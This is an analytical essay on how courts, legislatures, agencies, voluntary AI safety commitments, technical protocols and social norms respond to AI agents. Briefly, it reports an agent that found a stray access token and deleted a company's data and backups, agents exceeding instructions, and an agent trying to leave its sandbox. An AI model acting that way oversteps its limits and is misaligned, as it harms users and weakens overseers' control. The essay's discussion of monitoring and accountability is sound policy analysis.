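AI agents have no regulator like the SEC, so many of the first disputes will go to judges applying general law. Dickinson expects judges to cope. *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, a Brookings Institution paper, takes a similar view of self-driving cars and calls *products liability* (the law on harm from defective goods) "a time-tested framework". Judges did adapt the law to factory-made goods, but slowly. The last state to let injured people sue a careless manufacturer they had not bought from did so 50 years after the first.

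### From an injury to a precedent

A precedent starts with someone who has suffered harm and is willing to sue. Most American states allow two or three years to file a personal injury suit. In recent federal court statistics, the median civil case that goes to trial takes two to three years to get there, and an appeal then takes a little under a year. Timing varies widely in state courts, which hear most injury cases. A trial verdict binds only the two sides, so a precedent has to come from an appeals court, and only the courts below it must follow the ruling. If the state's highest court takes the case, it can take another year or more.

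Only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial. Judges end many cases early through procedural devices they have used for more than 200 years, according to Marquette Law School (2022). An appeal against an early dismissal can produce a precedent sooner than a trial would. Settling a case prevents this, and because the Prodigy case settled, no higher court reviewed its ruling on message boards.

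Five leading cases show how long the whole process takes when it succeeds:

| Case | Harm | Year of harm | Year of leading ruling | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heizer v. Kingsland & Douglass*, Missouri | A threshing machine broke apart and killed a farm helper | 1888 | 1892 | 4 |
| *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York | A car's wheel collapsed | 1910 | 1916 | 6 |
| *United States v. Causby*, Supreme Court | Low flights ruined a chicken farm | 1942 | 1946 | 4 |
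| *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, New Jersey | A new car's steering failed | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, California | A power tool threw a piece of wood at its user | 1957 | 1963 | 6 |

On that timetable, a suit over an agent's mistake in April 2026 would produce a leading ruling between 2030 and 2032, probably in a single state. Even if the use of agents grows more slowly, the judges would be ruling on an early version of the problem.

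### A rule that did not settle

Courts in other states may follow a precedent, change it or ignore it. Niblett and colleagues measured how those courts treated one doctrine, the economic loss rule, to test Rubin and Priest's theory that judge-made law moves towards efficient rules.

Suppose a builder installs windows badly and rain gets in. If the water ruins the owner's sofa, the owner can sue the builder in tort. If the only loss is the cost of refitting the windows, the economic loss rule bars a tort claim and the owner has to rely on the contract. The usual justification is that owners and builders can agree in advance who will bear such costs, and that they know their business better than a judge does.

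The modern rule that generally bars tort suits for purely financial losses dates from a 1965 California case about a truck that overturned because of faulty brakes, without injuring its owner. Courts began applying the rule to construction in the 1970s. Niblett and colleagues read 461 state appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and recorded the main exception, if any, that the court made in each. They called an exception "generally recognized" if the great majority of states accepted it. These covered fraud, damage to other property and a few specific duties, such as those in building codes. They called an exception "idiosyncratic" if other courts had rejected it in similar cases. For example, Colorado lets homeowners sue a builder in tort for a purely financial loss, but Utah does not.

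| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule and barred the tort claim | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognized exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

If the law was settling, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer. They did for about 25 years, falling to around 10% of decisions by the mid-1990s. Judges then began to make them more often, although construction had changed little. Data ending in 1995 would therefore have suggested that the law had converged. The direction of the reversal is clear, but the statistical evidence for it is modest, partly because judges made such exceptions in only 57 decisions over 35 years.

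Other courts had already considered and rejected most of the later idiosyncratic exceptions. Sympathy for the weaker side may explain some of these exceptions, but not all. Judges made them in 17.6% of cases in which a weaker party, such as a homeowner, sued a stronger one, compared with 7.4% when both sides were strong, but the rate was also 17.6% when a strong party sued a weak one. Judges' politics and the way states choose judges made no noticeable difference. The US Supreme Court's endorsement of the economic loss rule in a 1986 shipping case did not speed up agreement among the states.

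Experience helped, as courts were less likely to make idiosyncratic exceptions after a state's first ten decisions. A small state may therefore need decades to hear enough similar cases. The busiest states still differed widely. California's courts made some kind of exception in 53% of their cases and New York's in 16%. California was becoming stricter while Florida was becoming more lenient.

Niblett and colleagues studied one doctrine on a contested border between contract and tort, and they expect courts to agree faster on less controversial rules. They found that courts applied the rule with only the generally recognized exceptions about 88% of the time. A lawyer could therefore have predicted most outcomes, and the law in any one state may have been fairly settled even while the states disagreed.

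The doctrine is still a good test case for AI agents, because much of the harm they do is financial. Businesses lost time and money in the PocketOS deletion, but nobody was injured. A tort claim might depend on whether a judge treated the deleted data as property, like the sofa, or as part of a service that had gone wrong, like the windows. Courts could not settle the rule for windows in 35 years, so they may not settle it quickly for data.

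### Suing the manufacturer

Judges did better with defective products. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) begins with a threshing machine that killed Heizer, a farm helper in Missouri. The state's highest court rejected his widow's claim against the manufacturer because the farmer, not Heizer, had bought the machine. At the time, manufacturers were generally liable only to their own customers. Courts made an exception for inherently dangerous products, such as poisons, but the Missouri judges thought a threshing machine was more like a handsaw.

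New York's highest court broke with this reasoning in *MacPherson*. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product is likely to endanger people when carelessly made, the manufacturer owes a duty of care to those it can expect to use it. MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, and he could, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Massachusetts adopted the rule in 1946, and Mississippi, usually counted as the last state to adopt it, followed in 1966.

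In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of California proposed going further, to strict liability, in a case about a Coca-Cola bottle that had exploded in a waitress's hand, but no colleague joined him. Nineteen years later, in *Greenman*, he wrote the unanimous opinion adopting it. Illinois followed in 1965 and Missouri in 1969, which was 77 years after the Heizer decision. About half the states had the rule by the early 1970s. Wyoming adopted it in 1986. Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia never did, though some of them reach similar results through warranty law.

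| Rule | Made mainly by | First state | Median state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's duty of care to users who are not its customers | Courts | 1916 | By the 1940s | 1966 |
| Strict liability for defective products | Courts | 1963 | Early 1970s | 1986; five states never |
| Driver's licence | Legislatures | 1903 | 1931 | 1954 |
| Uniform act on electronic contracts | Legislatures | 1999 | 2001 | 2021; New York wrote its own law |
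| Notice of data breaches | Legislatures | 2002 | 2006 | 2018 |

Courts can spread a new rule about as quickly as legislatures can. Strict liability reached the median state in roughly eight years, faster than driver's licence laws but slower than breach notice laws. In 1965 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, included strict liability in its *Restatement* of tort law. The *Restatement* is not binding, but it helped judges by giving them wording to adopt.

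Bird and Smythe's *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012) found that state courts deciding whether to adopt the rule between 1963 and 1987 seemed to look mainly to other states in the same federal court region. This influence outweighed economic and political factors. Courts were also more inclined to adopt the rule when one party, whichever it was, controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. This is surprising because a united government can more easily overturn a ruling it dislikes.

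Judge-made doctrines spread less predictably than statutes. A legislator can introduce a bill at any time, but a court has to wait for someone to bring the right case. Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, saw this reliance on litigants affect the spread of 23 doctrines between 1876 and 1975. Lutz followed eight tort doctrines and found little overlap between the states that lead their region in legislation and those that lead it in judge-made law. So the first states to pass statutes on AI agents may not be the first to develop useful precedents.

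Scholars disagree about what caused the change to strict liability. Drake credits a group of academics and judges. Law schools of the 1920s taught students to see law as a tool of social policy, and those students were senior judges by the 1950s and 1960s. If this is right, a new idea may take several decades to move from law schools to the courts. Graham offers other accounts in *Strict Products Liability at 50*. In one, injured people and their lawyers pushed for the change. In another, negligence seemed poorly suited to common kinds of product case. The bottle case fits the second account, because the waitress could hardly have shown what went wrong at the bottling plant.

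The law was also less settled than the adoption dates suggest. Pushaw argues in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* that the drafters of the 1965 text did not foresee how far courts would extend it, to faulty designs and inadequate warnings. By the mid-1970s, small manufacturers were asking Congress for protection from lawsuits and rising insurance premiums. Drake reports that Congress passed only a modest measure in the early 1980s, which let manufacturers pool their risks. Many courts later returned to standards based on fault, especially for designs.

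### New technology in court

New technology causes further delays. Graham describes five patterns in how tort law has adapted to inventions such as cars, aircraft, television and Tasers.

Cases about frightened horses show how an untypical early dispute can influence the law for decades. In *Nason v. West* (1900), a carefully driven steam carriage had frightened the plaintiffs' horse. The New York court said that a machine "puffing and snorting through the streets" might be a nuisance but that this one was not, even though its novelty could scare horses. A California opinion from about 1952, reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, still quoted the passage long after horses had left the roads. The first appeals about AI agents might similarly concern chatbots that gave bad advice, leaving judges with precedents that are a poor fit for agents that move money.

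Judges also rely on analogies of form that hold up poorly over time. The Missouri court compared the threshing machine to a handsaw because both were ordinary tools, although a worker can inspect a handsaw and Heizer could not see inside the cylinder. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* considers elevators, autopilots and human drivers as possible models for self-driving cars, but prefers the horse because it too perceives and interprets its surroundings. The choice of analogy changes who pays. If an AI agent resembles an employee, the company that uses it is liable for mistakes it makes in the course of its work. If it resembles a defective machine, its maker may have to pay.

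An invention's danger can be hard to separate from its appeal, as with the speed of cars. *Torts v. Technology* (2016) points out that courts generally refuse to treat a whole category of product, such as trampolines, as defective, because people may reasonably choose the risk. Agents are useful because they can find their own way around obstacles, but that ability also led Cursor's agent to the token it used to delete PocketOS's data. A court that called this ability a defect would in effect be treating all agents as defective.

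Early adopters of a technology may find it harder to recover their losses than later, mainstream users. One reason is *assumption of the risk*, a defence against people who knowingly expose themselves to danger. Drake notes that even under Missouri's strict liability rule, an injured person could lose by "voluntarily and unreasonably" meeting a known danger. A company that gave an agent access to its live systems in 2026, after many published accounts of agents deleting files, would be more vulnerable to this defence than one that does so after agents have become ordinary office tools.

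There may be hardly any suits for years, because neither victims nor their lawyers know whether they can win. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings. Suppose a lawyer would receive a third of a $300,000 claim and would have to spend $60,000 on experts and staff time. With no precedent and an even chance of winning, the expected fee is $50,000, so the lawyer declines. A favourable precedent that raised the chance to 80% would raise the expected fee to $80,000, and the lawyer would accept. Lawyers therefore have the least reason to take the early cases that would create the precedent. Most losses from AI agents are probably much smaller than $300,000, which makes lawyers even less likely to take these cases.

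Gifford traces the main changes in American tort law to new technology, which alters how often people get hurt, how badly, how hard it is to prove who was responsible, and how useful society thinks the technology is. Together these factors determine whether the law settles on strict liability, negligence, or a no-fault system with limited damages.

In Gifford's account, American law before industrialisation mostly held people strictly liable for injuries, though few people sued. Railways caused many more severe injuries, and strict liability would have been very expensive for an industry that people valued highly, so courts turned to negligence in the mid-nineteenth century. Factories then injured so many workers, in ways so hard to prove, that legislatures created workers' compensation, a no-fault system. The first lasting state law dates from 1911, and Mississippi was the last state to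 adopt one, in 1948. Gifford expects self-driving cars to end up with a similar system.

Other historians explain the move to negligence by who gained from it. Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman thought judges shifted the cost of industrial accidents onto the injured. The change was also less uniform than it looks. Shugerman (2000), in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, studied how American courts in the late nineteenth century adopted an English precedent from the 1860s, in which judges held a mill owner strictly liable after the mill's reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine.

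Gifford's model is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because he does not say how much weight each factor carries. AI agents make mistakes often, the causes are hard to prove, and many people find the agents useful, which might point to a no-fault fund. But the model deals with bodily injury, and a system designed for that may not suit the typical loss from an agent's mistake, such as a few hours' work or a wrong purchase. Gifford also notes that companies and insurers who deal with each other repeatedly tend to settle by rules of thumb that depart from the formal law. Cloud providers and their insurers could develop such rules for agents' mistakes years before a court does, though only the parties would know them.

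### Three steamboat acts

Legislatures can move much faster than courts when they choose to. Congress passed three acts on steamboat safety in the nineteenth century, two of them within weeks of a disaster. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains why the first two acts fell short.

Congress left steamboats largely unregulated for three decades after Robert Fulton's *Clermont* proved steam travel practical on the Hudson in 1807. On April 25, 1838, the four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people killed or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act 73 days later. The act told district judges to appoint inspectors, who would check that hulls were sound and boilers safe, and it required boats to carry "suitable" lifeboats. It defined none of these terms, so each inspector applied a different standard. Inspectors also had to know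 about steamboats but have no financial interest in building them, and few people met both conditions.

In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire while racing a rival down the Hudson, and at least 70 people died. It carried about 500 passengers but only two lifeboats. Congress passed its second steamboat safety act 33 days later. The act prescribed materials for boilers, required a pressure test and introduced licences for pilots and engineers, but it did not forbid racing. Its technical detail suggests that much of the drafting had been done before the fire, so the disaster probably helped the act pass more than it shaped its contents.

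The second act made the boats safer but left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, probably killing more than 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard, who were mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The boat had a badly repaired boiler and was grossly overloaded, and corrupt or careless officials had let it sail. A stricter boiler standard would not have helped, because the crew was already breaking the existing one.

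This time Congress took almost six years to pass a law. The act of February 1871 created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to make rules, license officers, investigate accidents and limit passenger numbers. Congress did not need to overhaul steamboat safety again, and the US Coast Guard traces its inspection duties to this act.

The first rule came 31 years after the *Clermont*, and the law took 64 years to settle. The two quick acts dealt with the most recent disaster, whereas the slow one created an organisation that could keep up with later changes. Experience may explain the difference as much as deliberation does, since Congress could see by 1871 that local inspection had failed twice. The article gives no yearly death rate, so it cannot show how much each act improved safety. According to the article, the first act may even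 have met its own modest goal, which was only "better" security for passengers.

A statute on AI agents passed just after a disaster would probably resemble the Steamboat Act of 1838. Congress would quickly approve words such as "safe" and "suitable", but somebody would still have to decide what they meant for a purchasing agent or a coding agent. An agency could do that more consistently than scattered officials if it could write its own rules in time.

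### How long agencies take

A US agency making a rule usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to the important ones and then issues the final version. Opponents can challenge that version in court. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 the GAO found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

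Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in 1992 that rulemaking had "ossified". Courts had begun to demand a detailed justification for every important choice, and presidents and Congress had added requirements for analysis and review. As a result, he thought, agencies wrote fewer rules, avoided revising old ones for fear of reopening the whole process, and relied more on informal guidance. Marchant makes a similar complaint about the growing analysis behind each rule.

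Other researchers have looked for ossification, the slowing of rulemaking by added procedures, in large sets of rules and mostly have not found it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee concluded that extra procedures did not generally stop federal agencies from acting promptly, and that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was weak. Agencies still issue thousands of rules a year, many within a year or two of proposing them.

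Both findings can be true, because they concern different rules. Most of the thousands of rules are routine, such as an adjustment to a fishing season or a flight path, and hardly anyone objects to them. The GAO's cases and McGarity's examples are mainly rules that cost an industry money. Counts of finished rules also miss those that agencies abandoned, such as the CFTC's proposal for automated futures traders, or never dared to start.

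Earlier agencies seem to have issued important rules faster. The first air safety rules took seven months, and the first standards for new cars took less than two years. But procedure does not explain all of the later slowdown, because aviation companies had asked for regulation and car regulators could borrow from existing industry standards. Even in 2010, the SEC's market access rule took only ten months from proposal to approval, when brokers had less reason to fight it after the flash crash.

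A rule for AI agents would probably be one of the slow ones, because it would impose costs on large companies and depend on definitions that nobody has agreed on. If Congress gave an agency the necessary power in 2027, a rule that took the average time the GAO found would arrive in 2031, about when courts might set the first leading precedent. The agency could act sooner by starting with a narrow, reversible rule, as the SEC did with its six-month trial of trading halts.

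## Whether voluntary rules and technical standards change conduct, and how soon

Voluntary rules for AI agents could exist years before the first leading precedent, but following a rule can take much longer than writing it. People have written soft law on AI about as quickly as programmers agreed on robots.txt, but there is much less evidence that it has changed companies' behaviour.

### Soft law on AI up to 2021

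The largest count available in 2021 came from Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, also of Arizona State University. They looked for every use of soft law to govern AI, whatever the issue, institution or country, as Gutierrez explained in Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021). According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they found 634 programmes, such as principles, guidelines and private standards, published between 2001 and 2019. About 90% appeared in the last three years of that period, or roughly one every two days. Governments created 36% of the total.

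About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. These means included committees, indicators and internal procedures, so the figure probably includes many programmes that no outsider could enforce. The survey recorded what the programmes contained and did not test whether anyone's conduct changed.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was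 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the search found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security, so the worst result is also the hardest to interpret. Apple had been a signatory for only five months, while the first group had been signatories for 17. Some commitments also didn't fit some companies well, because a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to protect.

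High scores are hard to interpret too, because companies may have been doing the same things before they signed. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds it had set. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

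The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported in the month of the French summit that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise by the first deadline. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with frameworks and six signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts these eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken the promise. More than a year and a half after the commitments were made, 60% of the signatories had published a framework, the easiest part of the promise.

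The companies promised little in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

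Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. A company might also manage risks better or worse than its framework suggests.

### How the promises changed

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their frameworks whenever they like but commits them to explain changes and their reasons in public updates. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Among changes that altered what an existing commitment required, 75% weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document.

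That percentage leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If additions count as improvements, they and the strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the weakened ones. But Meta's 2026 revision alone accounts for 57 of the additions, and a new commitment may be much less important than an existing one.

Readers who rely on a company's own account of a revision will miss most of these changes. Zhu's strict test counts a change as silent unless the company's account identifies both the commitment and the direction in which it moved. By that test, 64% of the significant changes were silent, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By a looser test, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% were silent. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate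 as an example. It replaced that example with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

Zhu measured written promises. Language models did much of the coding under his supervision, with no second human coder. Two other models coded a sample and produced similar rates and the same direction of change, but they used Zhu's instructions, so they may share his errors.

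*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition weakens such commitments, because when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The revisions are consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that companies dropped early promises that had proved impractical. Zhu's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

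### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

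The accord is one page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
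3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer applies directly to AI agents, because an agent that searches for a stray access token may be entering a system in an unintended way. The other three layers address a gap that Stelling and colleagues had found in internal audit, where seven of the twelve frameworks they examined scored zero.

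Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The accord's text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee the effort.

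The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some 65 days later, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the SEC. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
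| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
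| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

In early December 2026 none of these deadlines had passed, so only the signatures and the dates were known. Even if all six companies meet every deadline, the public may learn little about how their models behave, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing and each company writes its own minimum standards. In 2023, five of the six had also promised the White House external testing. A much better test will be whether an auditor ever reports a serious failure and the company delays a model as a result.

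### Standards that committees write

Formal standards take longer than pledges because many organisations have to agree on the text. ISO/IEC 42001 took about three years to write, and two international standards bodies published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibilities. Independent auditors can certify that a company complies. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, about a year after publication. But a certificate covers only a company's procedures, so PocketOS's hosting company could have held one and still offered a command that deleted a customer's backups.

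The European Union had greater difficulty, because its AI Act depends on standards that did not yet exist. The Act describes duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and a company that follows a European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Because the main standards were still in draft in November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which legislators had already passed, by up to 16 months.

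### Protocols for agents

Companies have agreed much faster on how agents connect to tools and to one another. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It gives AI applications a common way to find out what an outside tool can do, send it a request and receive the result. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents exchange tasks, in April 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" describing its abilities and how to contact it.

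| Standard or protocol | Work began | Published | Early adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | About 2020 | December 2023 | Amazon's cloud business certified, November 2024 |
| European standards for the AI Act | May 2023 | Main standards still drafts in November 2025 | Not yet possible |
| Model Context Protocol | 2024, inside Anthropic | November 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 |
| Agent2Agent | Inside Google | April 2025 | More than 50 companies announced support at launch |

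A common protocol for connecting AI applications to tools needs no enforcement, because every company that adopts it saves work at once. Suppose ten applications each need to work with twenty tools. If every pair needs its own connector, programmers must write 10 × 20 = 200 of them. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 10 + 20 = 30. A company that stays out also has fewer tools to offer its customers. Companies have less incentive to adopt a rule that makes agents ask before deleting data, because it slows their work while much of the benefit goes to customers who might otherwise have lost files.

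Other standards deal with identity and access. OAuth 2.1 lets a service grant limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify. Blycha and colleagues describe these tools as increasingly capable, and mention products that confine agents, such as an Nvidia system that can quarantine an agent trying to leave its sandbox. Although the protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, they argue that none of these tools establishes who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used.

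The bakery's flour order shows the limits of the protocols. MCP could let the agent read the wholesaler's catalogue and place an order, and OAuth could prove that the bakery's account had given the agent access. The wholesaler would still not know whether the bakery had meant to allow 200 sacks, and a judge would still have to decide who pays if a customer falls ill. In the PocketOS case too, a valid token did not mean that Crane had authorised the deletion.

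Payment schemes come closest to recording what an agent is authorized to do. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a user signs a digital mandate that describes what the agent may buy, and a merchant or bank can check it later. The mandate would be useful evidence in a dispute over a purchase, but the parties' contracts and ordinary law would still determine who bears the loss. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published their own protocol for purchases through AI assistants the same month, so merchants may have to support more than one.

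Public standards bodies began work later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026 and announced a programme on agent standards in February. It also proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. These were requests and plans, and NIST's guidance is normally voluntary. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, one group is working on how programs identify themselves across different services. Another took up a way for bots to sign their requests, so a website can verify who sent them. Signed requests would fix one weakness of robots.txt, that a bot can give a false name, but the site would still have to decide which bots to admit.

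### How a voluntary rule becomes binding

Buyers and business partners can give a voluntary rule force through contracts. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, published by the Carnegie Council, gives the example of stem cell research, where the leading journals publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. In 2011, payment card networks told American shops that from October 2015, a shop without a chip reader would generally bear the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Many shops installed readers, and counterfeit fraud in shops fell sharply, although criminals moved to online purchases. Card networks could similarly make a merchant bear the loss on an agent's purchase if the merchant had not checked for a signed mandate. That might settle who pays for many small mistakes long before a court does.

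Courts can use a voluntary rule as evidence of what reasonable care required. In 1928 two tugboats off the American coast lost their barges and cargo in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radio receivers, and neither a statute nor a settled custom required them. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device. Companies therefore cannot protect themselves just by agreeing on a weak standard. A hosting company that still allowed agents to delete data instantly would have a weaker defense once its competitors had added a delay, and it might lose even if they had not. Blycha and colleagues argue that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm foreseeable, so a company will find it hard to claim that it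 had no warning.

Public promises carry legal risk. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging in part that its safety statements had misled the public. If such claims succeed, companies will have reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

Steam boilers show how insurers, statutes and standards can combine. In 1866, the year after the *Sultana* exploded, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began insuring boilers and inspecting the ones it covered. Owners who wanted insurance had to satisfy its inspectors, whatever the law required. Explosions continued, and in 1905 one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and Ohio passed one in 1911, which left manufacturers who sold across state lines with conflicting rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and published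 a common code in 1915. States and cities wrote the code into law over the following decades, and nearly every state now uses it.

The engineers who wrote the boiler code took about four years, slightly longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took, although boilers were a far older technology. Manufacturers had an urgent reason to agree on a code because some states had already passed binding laws. Binding laws for agents may therefore lead to voluntary standards rather than grow out of them, at least when the standards cost companies money. A few strict state laws could do more to produce a common safety standard than another round of pledges.

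Safety frameworks for AI models have already acquired some legal force. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and since January 1, 2026 California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish one. The voluntary practice became a legal duty in two years and four months, much faster than the boiler code did. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice must also send the AI Office each update to their framework within five business days.

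California's law enforces the commitments companies make but lets them decide what to commit to. A company that expects a fine for missing a precise threshold can replace it with a vague one, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no improvement in disclosure after the law took effect. Companies' published accounts of their revisions failed to identify 60% of significant changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and some companies may have planned theirs before it applied. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every significant change to a commitment and the direction of the change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but not of its largest, in which Zhu counted 86 significant changes.

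## How quickly social norms about AI agents are forming

Social norms don't need a vote or committee, so norms about AI agents could form sooner than standards or statutes. They have started to form in mathematics, where the share of new papers that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to about half in November. Other groups have moved much more slowly, including some that have had written rules since 2023.

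### How a norm forms

Baronchelli distinguishes three ways for a norm to arise. A formal authority, such as a government, can impose it. An informal institution, such as a journal or a university, can propose it but cannot compel outsiders to follow it. It can also arise from below, as people try to fit in with whoever they are dealing with. Within about two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, leading journal publishers had ruled that it could not be an author. Baronchelli warns that institutions copy one another, so the first or most prestigious to act may set the rule for everyone, even if it is not the best one.

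Bottom-up norms are the easiest to study in a laboratory. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each round, a computer randomly paired people and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people simultaneously typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Nobody earned extra for group-wide agreement, yet every group soon settled on one name.

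The experimenters then added a *committed minority*, confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one comparison, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

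A simple model shows why the threshold is so sharp. Suppose each person in a group of 24 uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used. With four confederates, the chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners were confederates is about 1 in 600. With six, it is about 1 in 55. Two more confederates make the first conversions about 11 times as likely, and each convert then helps convert others. Below the threshold, converts keep meeting people who use the old name, so they switch back.

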